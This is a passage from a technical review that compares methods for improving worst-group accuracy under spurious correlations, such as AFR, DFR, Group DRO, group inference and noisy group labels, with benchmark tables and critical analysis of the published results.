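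Yang and colleagues did not test AFR. On CelebA, selecting γ by worst-class accuracy would probably exclude a value of 8, because large values reduce accuracy on people who aren't blond. On a dataset like Waterbirds with a randomly drawn validation set, worst-class accuracy would give little reason to raise γ above zero, since the minority groups make up only 5% of each class.

### Estimating the groups

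Another option is to estimate the missing group labels and use the estimates in place of real ones. *LACER* (2025) clusters the validation images by their features and loss together to identify underrepresented groups. It then treats the clusters as groups when retraining the last layer, and uses no real group labels for training or model selection. On several image benchmarks, it performed comparably to last-layer retraining with true group labels.

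The method assumes that examples with similar features and high loss share a value of the spurious attribute. GEORGE's impure clusters on Waterbirds show how this can go wrong. Using the loss should help separate minority examples from their neighbors, but it also brings back the problem of mislabeled and inherently hard images.

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use distances in feature space to split each class into two groups. They compute each class's centroid, which is its average feature vector, and treat the examples closer to another class's centroid than to their own as the minority group.

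A simple model shows when this works. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and a spurious attribute a, which matches the label with probability ρ. Its features are

x = (B · a, y, noise)

where B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core feature. The centroid of class y is then at ((2ρ − 1) · B · y, y, 0). A minority example, with a = −y, is closer to the wrong centroid exactly when

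(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1

The spurious feature has to be only 5% stronger than the core feature at ρ = 0.95, but 2.2 times as strong at ρ = 0.6. Li and colleagues list weaker biases as a limitation.

The method flags exactly the examples that a nearest-centroid classifier would misclassify. Like AFR, it therefore treats misclassified examples as minority examples, and it has the same weakness if the core feature is the stronger one.

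After the split, Li and colleagues average the two parts of each class with equal weight. In the model, this cancels the spurious feature, which is +B in one part and −B in the other. They then learn a rescaling and a shift for each feature that move the examples towards this balanced average. They also fit a new last layer on equal numbers of examples from each part. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 87.9% with rescaling alone, 86.9% with balanced sampling alone, and 91.4% with both. They report the model from the last epoch, so they don't need group labels to decide when to stop.

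Luo and colleagues cluster the training images with a pretrained network, fine-tune Stable Diffusion to generate images of each cluster, and add generated images of the rare clusters to the training data. They then retrain the classifier's last layer on a synthetic set balanced across clusters, instead of the group-balanced validation set that DFR uses. They caution that some small clusters may reflect pose or lighting instead of a spurious attribute.

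The next table compares the worst-group accuracy of these methods with AFR's. It also includes XRM, another method that infers groups without any group labels, here combined with group DRO.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR, tuned | Validation | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| AFR, γ = 4, 100 steps | None | 84.4% | 72.1% | – | – |
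| Li and colleagues | None | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | – | – |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | – | 72.2% |

By these figures, methods without any group labels can match or beat tuned AFR. The comparison table in *Let Samples Speak* marks AFR, Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast as using no validation labels, which contradicts the papers that introduced them. There are also reasons to be cautious about the figures.

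Li and colleagues learn their rescaling on validation data. On Waterbirds, these data have balanced backgrounds, which can help a method even if it uses no group labels. Their theory also doesn't explain the result if the centroids come from the validation data, because ρ would then be 0.5 and no minority example would be closer to the wrong centroid.

Most of their lead on CivilComments could come from class balance or a difference in group definitions rather than from finding groups. Class-balanced last-layer retraining alone reached 80.7% on the four-group version of the dataset.

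The results are similar on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Li and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy there from 31.2% to 70.2%, but Yang and colleagues reached 73.7% on the same groups by weighting the classes equally, also without group labels. The gain is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the method can handle an unknown bias.

One experiment tests the case where the core feature is the stronger one. It swaps the roles in CelebA, so the model predicts gender and hair color is the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 90.6% to 92.4%, and average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%. The method did no serious harm, but this test was much easier than the colored digits where EIIL failed, because the ERM model was already accurate on every group.

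### ProME still needs group labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, propose a selection rule that makes better use of group labels but doesn't replace them. ProME trains its network without group labels and saves several checkpoints. It then fits a new last layer to each checkpoint and keeps the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy. Both the fitting and the ranking use validation data with group labels.

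The rule is useful because a checkpoint's accuracy before refitting poorly predicts its accuracy afterwards. Wang and colleagues trained four variants of their method on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards, and the variant that started lowest no longer ranked last. On CelebA, choosing among several refitted checkpoints gave 89.3%, compared with 86.9% for a single one.

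ProME reached 93.1% on Waterbirds mostly because of the labeled validation data. When Wang and colleagues kept the network fixed and fitted the last layer to group-balanced training images instead, accuracy dropped from 92.5% to 73.8% in a ten-run comparison. On CelebA, where the smallest training group is much larger, the same change lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The ranking is somewhat optimistic because ProME evaluates each last layer on the same images it used to fit it.

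### Data with no known spurious feature

A practitioner who doesn't know whether a dataset contains a spurious feature might still want to apply AFR as a precaution. Qiu and colleagues tested AFR on two datasets with no labeled spurious feature, CIFAR-10 and Camelyon17. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the worst class dropped by 0.3 points, which is within the reported margin of 0.5 points, and average accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 94.9%. On Camelyon17, AFR gained 2.1 points on one test set and lost 1.2 on the other.

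The paper's results support the claim that AFR does little damage on two fairly clean datasets after a search over γ and the learning rate. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that AFR is safe to use even when it's unclear whether the data contain spurious features. The paper doesn't test fixed defaults for γ and the learning rate, which someone without group labels would need.

The Camelyon17 results are also hard to interpret because the paper describes the two test sets inconsistently. According to the text, both come from hospitals absent from the training data, but according to the caption of the results table, the set on which AFR gained accuracy comes from the training hospitals and only the other comes from a new one. If the caption is right, AFR lost accuracy on the new hospital, where robustness matters most.

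AFR can reduce average accuracy far more on other data. On the chest X-ray benchmark, it raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% to 56.0% but lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 70.1%. That loss may be acceptable if the source of the image really is a spurious feature and its link to the disease will change, but not if AFR is suppressing a real sign of the disease. Tests on CIFAR-10 and Camelyon17 can't show that risk, since nobody has identified an easy core feature in either dataset that upweighting errors would suppress.

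## Accuracy compared with methods that use group labels

Methods can use group labels to train a model as well as to choose its settings. Group DRO uses them throughout training, and DFR uses them to fit the last layer. Comparing AFR with these two methods gives an idea of how much accuracy AFR loses by training without group labels.

### Group DRO

Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst off:

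L(θ) = max_g L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/N_g) Σ_{i in g} −log p_{y_i}(x_i; θ)

Each group's loss is an average over the group's own examples, so a group of 56 images can determine the objective as easily as a group of 3,498.

Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable, because a mini-batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains one or two waterbirds on land on average. Group DRO therefore keeps a weight q_g for every group. The weights start out equal and always sum to one. In the usual mini-batch version, each step does the following:

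1. Compute the average loss L_g of each group in the batch.
2. Multiply each q_g by exp(η · L_g), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce Σ_g q_g · L_g.

This serves the original objective because the maximum of Σ_g q_g · L_g over all possible weights is the worst group's loss.

Suppose the losses are 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.8 for landbirds on water, 1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for waterbirds on water, with η = 0.01. If these losses stayed constant for 100 steps, the group weights would move from 25% each to 12%, 25%, 51% and 12%. In real training, the extra weight lowers the loss on waterbirds on land, and another group's weight then starts to grow faster. AFR fixes its weights before the refit, so they don't respond to changes in the losses during it.

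The first two steps require a group label for every training example. *BARACK* (2022) reports that Group DRO generalized poorly when trained on only the group-labeled examples, because there were too few. Group DRO also needs regularization in large networks. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so there is little difference in loss on which to base the group weights.

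### The 2023 comparison

The table gives the results that Qiu and colleagues published with AFR in 2023. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent.

| | ERM | Just Train Twice | Correct-n-Contrast | AFR | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels used | Validation, for tuning | Validation, for tuning | Validation, for tuning | Validation, for tuning | All training data, plus validation for tuning | Validation, for fitting and tuning |
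| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 88.5 / 90.9 | 90.4 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 82.0 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 / 82.4 | 72.6 / 78.6 | – | 73.4 / 81.4 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 / 92.6 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 68.9 / 81.7 | 68.7 / 89.8 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
| Chest X-ray | 4.4 / 95.3 | 52.3 / 64.2 | – | 56.0 / 70.1 | – | 59.8 / 64.2 |

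Only the AFR column and ERM's chest X-ray result come from the team's own experiments. The team copied the other ERM figures and most of the Just Train Twice figures from *Just Train Twice*, and the Correct-n-Contrast and DFR figures from the papers that introduced those methods. They give no source for the Group DRO figures. The columns therefore differ in code and tuning effort as well as method, and on CivilComments the AFR and DFR papers also used different group definitions.

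AFR achieves between 81% and 93% of DFR's improvement over ERM on each of the five benchmarks. It achieves 95% of Group DRO's improvement on Waterbirds, 90% on CivilComments and 83% on CelebA, but only 56% on MultiNLI.

AFR's average accuracy is the same as DFR's on Waterbirds and CelebA and higher on CivilComments and chest X-rays. AFR therefore loses some worst-group accuracy by training without group labels, but little or no average accuracy. Both methods have lower average accuracy than ERM on every benchmark.

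### Which gaps exceed the noise

Qiu and colleagues tested whether AFR's lead over the next-best method that trains without group labels is statistically significant. The p-values were 0.022 on Waterbirds, 0.07 on MultiNLI and 0.10 on chest X-rays, so only the Waterbirds lead meets the usual threshold of 0.05. For the other two datasets, they had no standard deviation for Just Train Twice and treated its result as exact, which makes AFR's lead look more certain than it is.

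If every average comes from three runs, AFR trails DFR by about nine standard errors on CelebA (6.3 points) and about four on Waterbirds (2.5 points). On the other three benchmarks it trails by between 1.7 and 2.4 standard errors, too little to be confident of a difference with so few runs.

Repeated runs also use the same test images, so their standard deviation doesn't include the variation due to which images are in the test set. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so a gap of 6.3 points is about 11 photographs.

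The two clear gaps have partly different causes. On CelebA, AFR's errors don't distinguish blond men from the far more numerous blond women. Using weights based on the true groups in AFR's refit raised accuracy to 86%, so missing group information accounts for about 4 points of the 6.3-point gap.

On Waterbirds, DFR's validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, while AFR's reweighting set has about 11. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted DFR on group-balanced training images instead, it reached 90.2%, about the same as AFR. That version was at a disadvantage because the feature extractor had already trained on those images. Still, much of DFR's lead probably comes from having more new minority images.

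### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods outperform AFR on CelebA, but the differences on Waterbirds remain small. The next table gives worst-group accuracy from Jo and colleagues (2026), except for the SAGE row, which comes from Luo and colleagues. GIC and LEIA are two other recent methods that don't use group labels on the training data.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
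|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6 | 89.3 | 69.0 |
| AFR | Validation | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 |
| GIC | Validation | 86.3 | 89.4 | 72.5 |
| LEIA | Validation | 90.7 | 85.0 | 72.9 |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9 | 90.4 | 71.0 |
| SAGE | None | 89.5 | 85.7 | – |

LEIA also has an average accuracy of 95.2% on CelebA, almost the same as ERM's, so a method can raise worst-group accuracy without losing several points of average accuracy.

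Results for the same method vary between papers by about as much as many of these methods differ from each other. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4% in the 2023 table, 90.6% in Jo and colleagues' and 89.9% in Luo and colleagues'. AFR's 90.4% is within that range. Jo and colleagues also appear to have rerun AFR for their label-noise experiments. Without added noise, it reached 88.3% on Waterbirds and 80.9% on CelebA, 2.1 and 1.1 points below the published figures.

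AFR did much worse than Group DRO and POTER on a version of colored digits, scoring 53.5% compared with 73.1% and 72.5%. A quarter of the class labels in that dataset are deliberately wrong, so AFR gives extra weight to many mislabeled images.

SAGE, the method that generates images for rare clusters, comes within about 3 points of DFR on Waterbirds and CelebA without any group labels. On MetaShift, a small set of photographs of cats and dogs in different surroundings, it reaches 79.1%, compared with 72.8% for DFR, though the test set has only 460 images.

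Most of SAGE's gain on the two larger benchmarks comes from refitting the last layer. Adding the generated images to the training data without a refit raised worst-group accuracy only from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA. Luo and colleagues also refitted an ordinary network on generated images alone. On CelebA, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.5% to 82.6%, depending on the number of images, compared with 62.8% for real group-balanced images. But they ran DFR once, without its L1 penalty or averaging over several fits. Full DFR reaches 88.3% on CelebA, so the experiment doesn't show that generated images are better than real labeled ones.

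### Larger pretrained models

The 2023 comparison used only networks of modest size, such as ResNet-50 and BERT. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression on frozen features from CLIP, an image encoder pretrained on a very large collection of captioned pictures, and from its medical counterpart BiomedCLIP. They fitted it first without weights and then with weights inversely proportional to group size, estimating the groups from a small number of expert annotations. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

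| Classifier on frozen features | Waterbirds | CheXpert (collapsed lung) | ISIC 2020 (skin cancer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Weights from estimated groups | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |

Better pretraining doesn't remove the problem. On the skin images, a classifier with 98.2% average accuracy got every example in its worst group wrong. Group weights helped greatly on all three datasets, although they lowered average accuracy on the skin images to 74.8%.

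SpurCon trains a small network on top of the frozen features to bring together images of the same class that differ in the spurious attribute. It reached 87.1% on Waterbirds and 73.0% on CheXpert. DFR on a ResNet-50 reached 82.2% and 58.6%, but it used estimated attributes, which may explain why its Waterbirds result is so far below the published 92.9%. Nadir and colleagues did not test AFR, so its accuracy on such features is unknown.

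### Tuning with five labeled images

AFR has an advantage over DFR when group labels are scarce. Qiu and colleagues used the same small subset of the labeled validation set to choose AFR's settings and to fit DFR's last layer. They averaged results over nine runs, one for each pairing of three base models with three random subsets.

With few labels, AFR did significantly better than DFR on three of four datasets. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved nearly all of its gain with five labeled images. With the same five images, DFR did worse than ERM because it overfitted. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR as the number of labels grew.

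Five images provide very little information about which settings are best. If they are a random sample of the validation set, there is a 56% chance that none is a waterbird on land, and only an 11% chance that they cover all four groups. AFR probably did well because its search covered only values of γ between 4 and 20, most of which work on Waterbirds. The researchers also turned off early stopping on Waterbirds and CelebA when labels were scarce, since it tended to end the refit too soon. The experiment is good evidence that AFR tolerates a poor choice of settings within a suitable range, but five labels would hardly be enough to find that range on a new dataset.

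Delzer and Bender studied this harder situation in their April 2026 reproducibility study and found tuning unreliable. To illustrate why, suppose the validation set has only two images from a minority group, so the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right 90% of the time on the group would score higher than one that is right 60% of the time in only 55% of such tests. They would tie in 38%, and the worse model would score higher in 7%.

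In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds images altered just enough to change the model's prediction. It was also the only correction method in the study that needs no group labels. Bender helped develop it, so a test by another team would be useful. They applied Group DRO to an already biased model instead of using it from the start, so the study doesn't directly test the method as published.

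### Making a few labels go further

*BARACK* trains a model on a small group-labeled set to predict the groups of the remaining data, then uses the predictions for robust training. With 16 group-labeled training examples per group on CelebA, it outperformed methods that use no group information in training. Its worst-group accuracy approached that of fully labeled Group DRO as the number of group labels increased.

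Nadir and colleagues use an even simpler procedure. An expert labels a few images for each value of the spurious attribute, spread evenly over the classes. The method averages the features of the labeled images for each value, then gives every other image the value whose average is most similar to its features. This requires no further training, but the expert has to know what the spurious attribute is and find some of the rare combinations of class and attribute.

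*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao et al., 2025) uses the labeled examples as a target. The method estimates how changing each unlabeled example's weight would affect the loss on the labeled groups, adjusts the weights accordingly and retrains the last layer. Qiao and colleagues find that equal group shares are not always best, which agrees with Hill and colleagues' MultiNLI experiments, where accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. A method that learns its weights can find an unequal mix, whereas DFR always balances the groups exactly.

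### Wrong group labels

Group labels lose much of their value when even a small share of them are wrong. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyze what happens when each example's spurious attribute is recorded incorrectly with probability p. (The paper is also listed under the title *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations*.)

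If 5% of the attribute labels are wrong in a class with 950 majority and 50 minority examples, about 48 majority examples are labeled as minority, and about 48 of the 50 minority examples keep their label. About half of the examples labeled as minority are then majority examples, so upweighting this group increases their influence too.

For two equally large classes, let π be the share of all data in each minority group. The share that appears to be in each minority group is

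π' = (1 − p) · π + p · (½ − π)

After balancing by the faulty labels, the true share of each minority group is

(1 − p) · π / (4π') + p · π / (4 · (½ − π'))

The second column of the table shows the results of this formula for classes in which 5% of examples belong to the minority. The last column shows worst-group accuracy from a separate experiment on CelebA, in which Stromberg and colleagues refitted the last layer on data they had balanced using the faulty labels.

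| Wrong attribute labels | True minority share after balancing | CelebA worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 87.3 ± 0.5% |
| 5% | 25% | 83.8 ± 1.3% |
| 10% | 16% | 79.2 ± 2.1% |
| 15% | 12% | 78.7 ± 3.8% |
| 20% | 9% | 77.3 ± 3.0% |

AFR's published 82.0% falls between the results for 5% and 10% wrong labels. The experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that labels can lose their advantage when they are moderately unreliable.

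Stromberg and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with unlimited data, upweighting and downsampling lose accuracy equally as noise in the attribute labels increases. At p = 0.5, the labels contain no information, and both methods are no better than ERM. Wrong attribute labels hardly affected results on Waterbirds because the validation images used for the refit already have balanced backgrounds, and random errors don't change that balance.

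The researchers' own method, RAD-UW, trains a linear classifier with a strong L1 penalty, treats its errors as minority examples and upweights them in a second fit. It reached 83.5% on CelebA, but only 68.4% with an L2 penalty in the first step. RAD-UW ignores group labels when it trains, but the researchers tuned it on a separate set with correct group labels. The advice in the paper's alternative title therefore applies only to training data.

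Group DRO and group resampling tolerated more label errors in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025). They lost accuracy when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but they still beat ERM. One likely reason is that minority examples made up 12.5% of the data. At 10% noise, the formula gives a true share of 29% for a minority of that size, compared with 16% for a 5% minority.

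Automatic labeling introduces its own errors. Delzer and Bender ran each method that needs group labels once with true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters images by the regions that influenced the model's prediction. The tool performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size.

Correct group labels also give little protection against wrong class labels. When Jo and colleagues flipped 20% of the CelebA class labels, worst-group accuracy fell to 59.5% for Group DRO and 67.7% for AFR. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) reports that RAD failed catastrophically on one dataset when 20% of the class labels were wrong, and that correcting labels by comparing each example with its neighbors fixed the problem.

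### What additional labels buy

The next table sets the number of group labels each approach uses on two benchmarks against its published worst-group accuracy.

| Use of group labels | Method | Waterbirds labels | Waterbirds accuracy | CelebA labels | CelebA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SAGE | 0 | 89.5% | 0 | 85.7% |
| Choosing settings | AFR | 1,199 | 90.4% | 19,867 | 82.0% |
| Fitting the last layer | DFR | 1,199 | 92.9% | 19,867 | 88.3% |
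| Training the whole network | Group DRO | 5,994 | 91.4% | 182,637 | 88.9% |

A practitioner who already has a labeled validation set gains the most by fitting the last layer on it, as DFR does, instead of using it only to choose AFR's settings. On CelebA this adds 6.3 points without requiring more labels. Labeling the training set too takes another 162,770 labels and adds 0.6 points, which is within the noise. Training labels help more on MultiNLI, where Group DRO beats DFR by 3.0 points. They also need no manual annotation there, because a program can search for the four negation words.

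DFR's advantage depends on balancing the groups, not just the classes. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports that class-balanced DFR fell well short of the original in every case. It also cites a result of 92.6% for this version on Waterbirds, close to the group-balanced figure. On that dataset's balanced validation set, class-balanced DFR benefits from background labels even though it doesn't use them itself.

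SAGE beats AFR on CelebA without group labels, which suggests that computation can replace some annotation. But SAGE has to produce as many new images as the training set contains.

### When the labeled attribute is not the cause

All these comparisons assume that the labels describe the attribute responsible for the errors. Alloula and colleagues begin with a chest X-ray model for which this assumption was false. The model was more accurate for one sex, but resampling the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that men's and women's images differed in how often they contained these objects. When researchers balanced the test data for the objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

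Alloula and colleagues studied the problem by building four datasets with a similar structure. In their X-ray version, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, the spurious attribute is the presence of a pacemaker, and the second attribute is the patient's sex. The spurious attribute matches the diagnosis in 95% of images for one sex and 80% for the other. A model that used only the pacemaker would appear 15 points more accurate for one sex, even though sex would not affect its predictions.

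They then applied Group DRO and resampling with different definitions of the groups. The table shows accuracy for whichever value of the second attribute, such as sex, had lower accuracy, and the gap in accuracy between the two values. The figures are averages over both methods and all four datasets.

| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
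| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and class | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Spurious attribute and class | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and class | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Labels for the second attribute were no more useful than random groups. In the X-ray example, using labels for the pacemaker narrowed the gap between the sexes the most. Balancing by sex and diagnosis can't help because those four groups are already equal in size, so the pacemaker remains as predictive as before.

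Defining the groups by sex as well as by pacemaker and diagnosis still helps a little. If resampling balances only the pacemaker and the diagnosis, the two agree in 73% of the images for one sex and 36% for the other. Adding sex brings both figures to 50%. Dividing groups more finely did little harm in these experiments, so a practitioner who suspects several attributes can include them all if each group remains large enough.

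AFR's weights don't depend on group labels, so labels for the wrong attribute can't distort them directly. Those labels can still lead to a poor choice of γ, λ or stopping point. Alloula and colleagues found that the success of Just Train Twice, which also uses group labels only to choose between models, depended on which groups the labels described.
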